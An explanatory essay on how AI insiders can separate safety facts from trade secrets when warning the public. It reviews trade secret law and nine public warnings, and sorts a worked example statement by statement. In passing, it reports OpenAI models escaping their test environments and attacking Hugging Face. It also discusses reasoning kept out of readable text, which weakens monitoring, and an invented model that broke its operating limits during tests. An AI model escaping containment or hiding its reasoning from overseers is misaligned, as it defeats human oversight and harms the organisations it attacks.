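# Separating safety facts from trade secrets in AI insiders' warnings

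## What a trade secret is and what a safety warning has to say

People inside artificial intelligence companies often know things about the risks of AI that nobody outside can find out, such as which tests a company ran before it released a model, how the model did, and whether managers overrode staff who objected. An AI insider is a current or former employee, contractor or adviser who has such non-public information. A safety warning is an insider's statement that a company's AI system or conduct puts people outside the company at risk. A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors lack it and that the company takes reasonable care to keep secret. Insiders usually learn about risks and trade secrets through the same work, so anyone who writes a warning, or assesses one as a lawyer, journalist, regulator or judge, must work out how far the safety facts and the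 trade secrets overlap.

Suppose one warning contains the sentence "The company put the model in front of users before its safety board had approved it", and another the sentence "The company built the model so that part of its reasoning never turns into text". Both have counterparts in public disputes about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the US legislators Warren and Trahan described a 2022 test in India of a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine. It used GPT-4, a model then unreleased, which OpenAI's safety board had not yet approved. The sentence about reasoning resembles what Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported about OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had built part of Astra with "recurrent depth", a technique that passes data through the same layers of a model several times. It cuts the computing power that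 each prompt needs, but some of the model's reasoning then takes place outside natural language, where people cannot easily read it. (Recurrent depth belongs to a model's architecture, its internal layout. A sentence about a training method would raise the same question.)

Under trade secret law, the company has a good claim to keep the technique secret but a poor one to keep the missing approval secret. An employment contract may still forbid the insider to mention either.

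### The federal definition

The main American definition of a trade secret is in title 18 of the United States Code, in paragraph (3) of *§1839. Definitions* (2021). It lists many kinds of information and sets two conditions, one about secrecy measures and one about economic value.

The list covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", including methods, processes, procedures and codes. *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, from an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for federal prosecutors, describes the definition as "very broad". At an AI company it plainly covers model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It can also cover a launch plan, which is business information. Almost any fact meets this part of the definition, so an insider gains nothing by arguing that a fact concerns management and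 not engineering.

An insider can reveal a trade secret without having copied a file. Under *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, facts an employee memorised at work may be trade secrets if they meet the definition. The employee's own skills are not trade secrets. An engineer who has become good at rescuing unstable training runs may take that ability to another employer, but may have to leave behind the particular settings that rescued one company's run. Under the same instruction, a new combination of public facts can qualify even if every one of them is generally known. For example, each website in an AI model's data mix may be open to anyone, but the proportions may still be a valuable secret. In one dispute over disclosing such information, Elon Musk's company xAI went to court against a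 Californian law on disclosing the data behind chatbots. It failed in August 2026 to have the law paused, according to International Business Times UK's *'Strains Credulity'* (2026).

The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". For a training recipe, these might be limits on which staff can open the files, access logs, and confidentiality agreements. The measures need not be perfect, and the Ninth Circuit notes that prosecutors do not have to prove that the secret never got out. But a company that has described its method at a public conference cannot later claim the details it disclosed there as a trade secret.

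Information must actually be secret, however carefully its owner protects it, and the jury instruction lists actual secrecy as a separate element. In 2016 Congress changed whose knowledge matters, from "the public" to another person who can obtain economic value from the disclosure or use of the information. If engineers at all the leading laboratories already know that a certain data filter works, the filter is not a trade secret, even if few members of the public have heard of it. The information must also not be "readily ascertainable through proper means", and the statute's list of improper means leaves out reverse engineering and independent derivation. For example, any customer can measure how fast a released model answers.

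The Astra case shows how part of a trade secret can become public while the rest stays secret. After The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, any competitor could read that OpenAI used the technique. OpenAI researchers answered that they had limited how far the model relies on it, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised more details of the architecture later. The exact limit, and how OpenAI chose it, could still be secret.

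The last element is independent economic value, which means the information must be worth something because others who could profit from it do not have it. The value may be "actual or potential", so a technique that has not yet reached a product can qualify. Recurrent depth easily qualifies, since a rival who learned how to make it work could save on computing costs that customers complain about. A failed experiment can also qualify, because a rival who knew about it could avoid repeating it. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, counts knowledge of what does not work among the possible secrets of an AI company, along with system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), research ideas and computing resources.

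The missing approval is harder to count as a trade secret. A company might pay a good deal to keep it quiet, because customers and regulators would react badly to its conduct. But a competitor cannot build a better model by learning that a safety board was bypassed in India. This reasoning has to be tested on each fact separately, and it has limits. Hattingh argues that even the fact that a developer is pursuing a certain capability could be a trade secret, if the company treats it as one and exposure would end the company's lead.

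The Congressional Research Service (2014) describes what American trade secret law protects as "secret, valuable business information". State statutes, most of which follow a common model, and the European Union's 2016 directive apply similar tests.

An insider can break trade secret law without stealing anything. Under the United States Code, a person misappropriates a trade secret by disclosing it without the owner's consent if they learned it while bound to keep it secret. Most employees with access to technical work are bound in this way, though the law grants immunity for certain confidential reports to officials and lawyers.

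### Three other reasons for silence

People often confuse trade secrecy with contractual confidentiality, legal privilege and the danger that some information would pose if it spread. Each has its own test, so a fact may meet one without meeting another.

A contract can make almost anything confidential, including facts that no competitor would pay for. In October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dismissed the three for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company disputes this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Both "confidential"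 and "sensitive" are broader terms than "trade secret", so neither establishes whether a rival could have used what the researchers are said to have shared. The same was true in an earlier case outside the AI laboratories, when Christopher Wylie revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal) singles out liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements as the legal risk in that case.

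Legal privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives a lawyer's advice. When the client is a company, the privilege normally belongs to the company, and an employee cannot waive it alone. The same event can involve both privileged advice and a safety fact. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Murati testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. The privilege does not cover the fact that a model bypassed the board, because that is a fact about conduct, but it may well cover what the lawyers advised. If an insider combines the two in one sentence, the company can object to the whole sentence.

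Some information would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact prompts that get a model to explain how to make a pathogen. These prompts may be worth little to a competitor. They are held back because a reader could use them to hurt people, and that reason applies to the company as much as to the insider. A company can give up a trade secret, release a former employee from a contract or waive its privilege, but its consent does not make instructions for building a weapon safe to publish. Lawmakers have also treated safety and security as separate grounds from trade secrecy. Hattingh examined bills from New York, California, Michigan and Illinois as they stood in September 2025, and all of them listed public safety, national security and cybersecurity alongside trade secrets as grounds for redaction, the removal of passages before others see a document.

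One file can raise all of these problems. A test report on a model's knowledge of biology, for example, might contain dangerous prompts, an unusually cheap testing method that rivals would like to copy, and a comment from the legal department, all covered by the employment contract. Removing the prompts, the method and the legal comment may leave only the facts that the model crossed the company's own danger line in March and that the company released it in April. The contract would then be the only one of the four reasons left for keeping the report secret.

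### What a warning needs to contain

The imagined report describes an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Companies often run evaluations before releasing a model to look for dangerous abilities. The danger line would come from a safety framework, the published document in which a company says which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. Some companies call theirs a "Responsible Scaling Policy".

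Describing how evaluations feed into a launch takes very little technical detail. A Sun Journal article gives OpenAI's account of how it tested its model GPT-4o. Staff held dry runs some weeks ahead and booked human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A Safety Advisory Group was to receive a scorecard of risks and advise the company's leaders. If the results had been alarming, the fallback was to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. An insider who believed that this process had broken down could say at which step and when, without describing how the model works.

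Before anyone can act on a warning, they need to know what happened, why it is dangerous, how the insider knows, and what should be done about it. Public warnings have often lacked detail on one or more of these points. When OpenAI insiders went to the press in 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the only specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's organisers, was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. This roughly described what happened but gave almost no basis for the belief. Microsoft denied it, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee's report, as Warren and Trahan recount. A date or the name of the missing approval, neither of which is engineering knowledge, would have made the first denial harder to make.

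An insider can usually describe what happened and request action, such as delaying the release, running the test or letting an outside evaluator in, without giving technical detail. Explaining why something is dangerous can require it. For a bypassed safety board, the insider need only say what the board was there to catch. For Astra, the insider would have to explain monitorability, which is how far people or software can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes out. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that after OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their written reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what they had done. A reader cannot understand the worry about Astra without learning that some of its reasoning leaves no such record, which reveals something about its design.

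Explaining how the insider knows may or may not reveal a trade secret. "I was in the meeting" gives away no know-how, but if the evidence is a set of test results, a specialist may want the scores, the prompts and the test conditions. Hattingh goes further and argues that a general description of a safety test will sometimes fail to convey the risk, so outsiders may need "deep access", even to databases or model weights. This seems right for someone who has to measure how dangerous a model is. But a warning usually only has to give a regulator or a board good enough reason to ask for the records. The danger can be measured later, under whatever protection the law provides.

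### Governance facts and technical know-how

So a warning mostly has to say what a company decided, did, omitted or promised. These are governance facts, such as the skipped test and the overruled objection. Technical know-how is information that helps someone build a competing system: architecture, data mix, training recipe, weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists data acquisition, safety and security practices, pre-deployment testing, and downstream impacts as the areas in which the public knows too little about AI companies. Practices and testing can mostly be described as governance facts. Data acquisition can involve both kinds of information, because "the company used data it had promised not to use" is about conduct, while the full list of sources is close to technical know-how.

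The terms "governance facts" and "technical know-how" do not appear in the federal definition of a trade secret, and a judge would apply the statute's own elements. The distinction is useful for a first sorting because technical know-how tends to pass the test of independent economic value, while governance facts tend to fail it. An evaluation can include both, since a model's failure on a test is usually a governance fact but the way the company built the test may be know-how.

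Insiders have accepted that trade secrets deserve protection. On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter asking AI companies to commit to four principles. Under the third, staff would be free to raise risk-related concerns with the public, the board, regulators or a suitable independent organisation, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". The signatories treated confidential information separately and less strictly. Under the fourth principle, a company would not retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed, though the signatories agreed that nobody should release such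 information unnecessarily.

In *The Open Letter*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond criticised the letter for dwelling on legal protection when the dangers needed attention, and called this a missed conversation. The letter is thin as a warning, since it reports no particular event at any company. The signatories wanted conditions under which insiders could give details, and they complained mainly about "broad confidentiality agreements", not trade secret law. They did not define a trade secret or say who should decide whether a given safety fact is one.

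## What AI insiders' warnings have disclosed so far

Insiders have given the public many details, mostly through reporters and occasionally under their own names. Very few of these details would help anyone build a competing model. Of nine prominent warnings that became public between May 2024 and November 2026, only one contained any technical know-how, and it contained little.

The nine are well-known cases in which the press reported at least one fact from inside a company, not a random sample. This criterion excludes several resignation statements. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote in February 2026 that the world was in peril, but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. The same week, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew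 (2026) reports her fear that OpenAI would abandon its pledges about the ads, but the ads and the pledges were already public. The list also omits the three safety researchers in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), whose case concerns what they allegedly shared in private.

All nine warnings concern OpenAI, with Microsoft and Anthropic each involved in one. The nine don't include warnings that went only to a regulator, a lawyer or a company's board, and those may well contain more engineering detail.

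### Skipped steps and unkept promises, 2022 to 2025

The oldest event is Microsoft's 2022 test of the new Bing in India, which lacked approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a body Microsoft shared with OpenAI. OpenAI's directors seem to have heard of a problem of this kind before the public did. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in The Atlantic based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the summary, before the directors briefly removed Altman in 2023, they had discovered that he had not been forthcoming with them on a range of issues, including a breach of the safety board's protocols. The public learned which company, country and product were involved in the India test and that it lacked approval, but nothing about the design of GPT-4.

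The next warning concerned computing power that OpenAI had promised for safety research. In July 2023 the company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his complaint about the company's priorities. Leike also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Altman publicly conceded to him that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised share. Its sources only had to compare what OpenAI had promised with what it delivered. They didn't need to give an exact count of processors,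 which might have helped a rival learn something about OpenAI's capacity.

That same month OpenAI launched GPT-4o. People familiar with the launch later said that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet a date set by its leaders. The Sun Journal reports that staff received invitations to a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had cut no corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team, which is responsible for such tests, said that a week had been enough but agreed that the schedule had been squeezed.

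In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess its newest models from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

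### A complaint about the data

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped gather the internet text that the company used to train GPT-4. In October 2024 he told The New York Times that OpenAI had broken copyright law by training on protected works without permission, and that its chatbots competed with the people and websites whose work they were trained on.

Balaji could not make his complaint without mentioning the model's training data, because the alleged wrong lay in that data and in what the company did with it. Training data is also one of the things AI companies guard most closely.

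Even so, Balaji disclosed little: he named a kind of data and a use of it, but published no list of sources, proportions or filtering method. In an essay on his website, he argued the legal point largely from public material, such as the fall in traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI replied that it trained on publicly available data and that fair use protected the practice. Someone trying to prove infringement of particular works would need to examine the dataset to see which ones OpenAI had copied. Lawyers for The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI over copyright, named Balaji in a court filing that November as someone who held relevant documents.

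### The emails about monitoring

On September 29, 2026, The New York Times reported on emails that two OpenAI employees had sent to top executives some months earlier. The employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models well enough during tests to gauge their capabilities or keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company then added no security protocols.

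OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries part of the Times report, adds that the reporters had seen the messages. This matters when assessing the warning, because the messages record both the objection and the answer, while most of the other warnings rest on what people remembered or concluded.

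The Phoenix news portal (凤凰网) published a fuller account in Chinese, *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Employees had raised concerns about the testing for months. They had also asked whether the software OpenAI used to manage its everyday security work had flaws. Each time, they said, the company either ignored them or acted too slowly. They said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

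Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took every report or concern seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He also conceded that OpenAI needed to improve its safety practices faster, and said it had slowed some of its development. In the reported reply, he did not deny that the exchange had taken place. OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models, and the day before the Times report it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns.

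The emails, as reported, concern only conduct: who warned whom, what the executives answered and what the company did next. They include nothing about how anyone built the models. They also don't specify what sort of monitoring was missing, which could have been a person watching the test, a program that reads the model's written reasoning, or a log of network traffic. A competitor would have learned very little from that detail, though it might have interested an attacker.

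### Robinson's essay and Coxon's posts

Four days later, on October 3, The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Few people can have known more about OpenAI's test results, but the passages that the press quoted include none of them. He based his argument on how the company works.

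Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system, looking for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Citing the Hugging Face attack, he argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster.

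Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) contains two facts that only an insider could supply. Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, or of helping the financial system grow without collapsing. He also wrote that he and his colleagues were sprinting so hard that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them. His description of the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values as "coarse" is closer to technical information, but a competitor could not use it to build or improve a measure.

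Pusateri replied that OpenAI makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and that it was strengthening its monitoring and the security of its test environments. The reply did not address the point about staffing. Robinson's account and Pusateri's could both be accurate, since a company may hold back some models and still employ nobody who has run a reactor.

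Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years of research on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and much of a company's most valuable know-how concerns it. His posts, as quoted in the press, disclosed none of that know-how. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

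The one internal fact Coxon disclosed was about candour. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and that he heard the same people express fear in private, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). People at Anthropic largely confirmed this. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026).

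### Warnings about security

The last of the nine contains the most detail about a company's systems. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, is based on accounts from five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. It appeared in November, after federal agents had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, staff had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology relatively easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

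The sources said access was so easy because OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could also see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, two widely used outside services. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

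None of this is technical know-how, but it could help somebody steal some, so an insider who writes such a warning has to consider security as well as trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository contained neither all of its code nor the model weights. Two people familiar with the matter said the company had begun to change its approach, and one of them said that in August it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

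### The count

| Warning and year it became public | Facts disclosed | Technical know-how | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India (2024) | Microsoft tested GPT-4 without the joint safety board's approval | None | Microsoft denied it, then reversed itself |
| Superalignment's computing power (2024) | The team did not get the share that OpenAI had promised | None | Altman conceded to Leike that the company had more to do |
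| GPT-4o tests (2024) | OpenAI squeezed the tests into about a week and planned the party first | None | Schedule squeezed, but no corners cut |
| Balaji on training data (2024) | OpenAI trained on copyrighted works without permission | A little: the kind of data and its use | The data was publicly available and the use lawful |
| Shorter testing (2025) | OpenAI cut testing time from months to days | None | Evaluations had become more efficient |
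| Coxon's posts (2026) | Executives and researchers voice fears in private that they soften in public | None | Anthropic's alignment lead and chief executive largely agreed |
| Emails on monitoring (2026) | Two employees warned of poor monitoring; executives cited the release schedule | None | OpenAI takes concerns seriously but must improve faster |
| Robinson's essay (2026) | No colleagues he met had experience in high-hazard industries; no time for big changes | None | OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when needed |
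| Security lapses (2026) | Staff complained for years about wide access to code and documents | None, but some detail about infrastructure | The most sensitive work and the weights are elsewhere |

The count is one in nine. A stricter count could be zero, since Balaji told competitors almost nothing they could use, and a looser one could be two if it included the security warnings. Adding the leak about Astra's architecture, where the danger lies in the technique itself, would change the original count to two in ten.

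The low number is good evidence that an insider can make a serious complaint public without revealing engineering details. It is weaker evidence about how much of that detail a warning needs, because the sources, their lawyers or their editors may have removed some before publication, and a published article does not show what was cut.

### What the missing detail cost

The warnings lacked technical detail, but companies could seldom use that to deny the facts. Microsoft tried to deny the facts about the Indian test and had to reverse itself. OpenAI disputed how much the shared repository exposed, but not that it existed. In the other seven cases, the companies' reported replies did not refute the central facts.

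Companies had more success in disputing what the facts meant. OpenAI acknowledged that it had rushed its tests of GPT-4o but denied that rushing had made them worse. A year later, when its tests were even shorter, it said they had become more efficient. That may be true, since an automated test can do in an hour what once took a person a week. To rebut it, an insider would have had to say which tests the company had dropped, or which dangers the automated tests missed and why, and that explanation might well have included know-how.

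It is harder to establish from governance facts how serious the danger was. A skipped test shows that a company broke its procedure, but not whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, published in August 2024, rated the model's overall risk as medium, and the company's safety framework allowed it to release models rated medium or lower. On the company's own scale, then, the model whose tests it had rushed was fit for release. A sceptic can answer that the rating is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Nobody outside OpenAI could settle that argument without the test results and some knowledge of how the company had obtained them.

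The Bing case has the same gap. When Microsoft opened the new Bing to the public in February 2023, the chatbot insulted some users and told a reporter that it loved him. This embarrassed Microsoft but was far from catastrophic. The missing approval in India does not show whether the safety board would have caught this behaviour or found something worse.

Sometimes disclosing technical know-how would not have helped outsiders assess a warning. For example, how much harm OpenAI did by withholding computing power from the Superalignment team depends on what the team would have discovered with it, and nobody could learn that from a description of OpenAI's models.

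An insider can, however, indicate how serious a danger is without giving away a technique. The most useful sentence in the 2025 report came from the tester who recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities had taken two months to appear. It shows why a test lasting a few days might miss something, without revealing how GPT-4 works. A statement that a model had crossed the company's own danger threshold would also convey severity without disclosing a technique.

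Later events can also provide evidence that a warning lacked. When the two employees wrote their emails, the executives had to weigh a possible danger against a fixed date, and they kept to the date. The emails looked far more serious after the attack on Hugging Face, but they do not prove that better monitoring would have stopped it. To establish that, an investigator would need to know how the models got out and what the missing monitoring would have recorded.

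The broadest warnings gave readers the least to act on. OpenAI could have used a single counterexample to refute Robinson's remark about his colleagues' experience, but his larger claim about culture met an equally general assurance. A commentary on the essay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), asked for real evidence that AI must slow down instead of another open letter from someone who had left. It also relayed readers' demand that people who resign on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out. Coxon's post raised hardly any factual dispute, since Anthropic's own leaders agreed with so much of it. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that it left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The post told people how frightened the builders were, and revealing a pretraining recipe would not have helped them decide how to respond.

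More specific warnings seem to draw more specific answers. The sources who described OpenAI's shared repository got a reply about repositories and weights, which an auditor could check. But technical proof does not guarantee that a company will listen. In July 2026, outside researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and Stuckey disparaged how far they had gone to demonstrate the flaw. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500.

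## Testing each fact in a warning for trade-secret status

Reporters, editors and perhaps lawyers worked on most of the published warnings before release, but an insider with a first draft has to separate safety facts from trade secrets alone. The simplest way is to split the draft into single statements and test each one. A statement is likely to be a trade secret only if it is not yet public, the company guarded it, and a competitor who learned it could build or sell something better.

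The questions follow the elements of the legal definition, but the answers are predictions because, as Hattingh points out, often nobody knows for certain whether something is a trade secret until the parties have argued about it in court. A lawyer, journalist or judge who receives the warning can ask the same questions about it.

### Splitting the draft

Suppose a member of a company's testing team writes a memo in March about a model the company will release in April. One sentence of the draft reads: "We tested for five days instead of four weeks because the April 14 launch was already fixed, although the model had scored 71 percent on our private biology test." The company could object to the whole sentence because of the score or the launch date.

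Two claims belong in separate statements if one could be true while the other is false. The sentence contains four such claims: the company shortened the tests, it set the launch date before it had the results, the launch is on April 14, and the model scored 71 percent. The word "because" adds a fifth claim, about motive. This insider has no document that shows why the company shortened the tests, so they drop that claim.

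### Asking the three questions

To find out whether a statement is public, the insider should search the sources competitors would check, including the company's safety reports, research papers, conference talks, court filings and the press. It helps to save dated copies of what they find. A rumour doesn't settle whether the statement is public. If a newspaper has cited unnamed sources on a model's architecture, an engineer who confirms the report still tells competitors something new.

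The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1127* cites a 1995 decision under which an anonymous online post, even a short-lived one, can end a trade secret's legal protection. But an insider can't take advantage of this by posting the information first, because the company could sue over the post itself.

The second question seldom settles whether a fact is a trade secret at an AI company, because access controls and confidentiality agreements cover most internal documents. But the company may have told customers or outside testers something without asking them to keep it confidential, and there are some facts it has no right to suppress. *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) gives the examples of employees' own salaries and injuries at work, which employees are free to disclose.

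Most of the sorting therefore depends on the third question. One way to answer it is to imagine sending the statement alone to the heads of engineering and sales at a rival company. The statement has competitive value if they would change a design, skip an experiment, cut a price or move a launch because of it, and probably has none if they would only read it with interest or forward it to a journalist. A sale price is also good evidence, and the Department of Justice tells prosecutors that they can prove a secret's value by showing what it sold for on the open market.

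Some answers will be "perhaps", and the insider should record them that way. Separately from the trade-secret test, the insider should check whether a reader could use each statement to hurt people.

### The memo, statement by statement

After splitting, the invented memo comes to twelve statements.

| Statement | Already public? | Guarded? | Could a rival build or sell something better? | Result |
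|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company cut its danger tests from four weeks to five days | No | Yes | No | Probably not a trade secret |
| The head of testing objected in writing, and the chief executive overruled the objection | No | Yes | No | Probably not a trade secret |
| The company fixed the launch date before it had any test results | No | Yes | No | Probably not a trade secret |
| The company promised a test by outside experts and never held it | The promise is | The omission is | No | Probably not a trade secret |
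| The model crossed an internal danger threshold for biology | No | Yes | Perhaps, since it shows what the model can do | Contestable |
| The model scored 71 percent on the company's private biology test | No | Yes | Perhaps, if the rival knows the test | Contestable |
| The model broke its operating limits nine times during tests | No | Yes | Hardly, from the number alone | Contestable |
| The launch is on April 14 | Not yet | Yes | Yes, by timing its own launch | Contestable, and only until the announcement |
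| The model sends each piece of text to 4 of its 96 specialised subnetworks | No | Yes | Yes | Probably a trade secret |
| Scientific papers make up 18 percent of the training data | No | Yes | Yes | Probably a trade secret |
| Late in training, the company retrained the model on corrected versions of its own mistakes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably a trade secret |
| An old upload page lets anyone reach the server that stores the model's weights | No | Yes | Probably not | Too dangerous to publish, whatever its legal status |

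The three statements about architecture, data and training are easy to classify as trade secrets, because a rival could copy what each one describes or at least use it to skip some experiments. They are also easy to leave out of the warning, because a reader can't learn from any of them whether the model is safe.

The statement that the model crossed a danger threshold is contestable. A competitor can't build anything from it, but does learn that the company's model can do something hazardous in biology, and perhaps something useful too. The threshold's definition may also be worth protecting if the company has never published it.

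Someone who has not seen the test can learn little from the score, but a competitor can learn more if it has hired one of the test's designers or can compare the score with those the company published for earlier models. The test's design is more sensitive. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from a one-line description of its basic premise. An insider can avoid both problems by saying only whether the score was above the level at which the company had planned to stop.

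It is hard to think of a product decision that knowing there were nine incidents would change. A list of what the company had tried before each incident could change one, because it would show which safeguards fail. The launch date is the most likely of the four facts to be a trade secret, because a competitor that knew the date could release its own model a week earlier or cut its prices that day.

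The security flaw shows why the insider has to check separately whether a fact is dangerous to publish. A Jotwell review of work by the law professor Camilla Hrdy notes that keeping a password secret is important but gives its owner no competitive advantage in itself. A flaw in a server may well fail the test for a trade secret for the same reason, yet anyone who read about it could steal the weights. The insider should report the flaw to someone who can fix it, and should leave it out of any public version of the warning.

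### What the first four statements prove

With everything else removed, the warning could read: "The company cut its danger tests from four weeks to five days. It set the launch date before it had any results. The head of testing objected in writing, and the chief executive overruled the objection. The company publicly promised a test by outside experts but never held it."

This is still a serious accusation. The company itself had planned four weeks of testing, so it tested less than it had thought necessary. The written objection proves the chief executive knew of the problem before the launch. Because the company broke its promise, people outside it were relying on a check that didn't exist. The order of events shows that the company had committed to a launch date without knowing what the tests would find, though it could still have postponed.

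A director or regulator can also check each statement by asking for the matching record: the test schedule, the objection and the reply to it, the launch plan, or any correspondence with the outside experts. They don't have to trust the insider or understand how the model works.

The four statements don't prove that the model is dangerous, or that five days were too few. The company could answer, as OpenAI did in 2025, that its tests had become more efficient. Of the eight statements the insider removed, the one about the threshold would do the most to counter that answer. A reworded version would give away less: "The model crossed a danger threshold at which the company's own rules call for stronger safeguards." It omits the subject, the test and the score. If the insider risks disclosing one contestable fact, this is probably the one to choose, subject to a check on what competitors could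 infer by combining it with facts they already have.

### Why governance facts fail the value test

The answer in the first four rows of the table is "no" because a trade secret must have independent economic value, and that value has to come from competitors not having the information. A company may lose a great deal when a governance fact gets out, since customers may leave, a regulator may open an inquiry, and people may sue. But the company would suffer these losses even if no competitor used the fact, and the fact contains nothing a competitor could use.

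If every competitor learned about the five days of tests and the proportions of the training data, under a binding promise to tell nobody else, the company might lose its lead because of the data proportions. The shortened tests would not harm it as long as competitors kept the promise. If customers and regulators learned both facts instead, and competitors learned neither, the shortened tests would harm the company and hardly anyone would care about the proportions.

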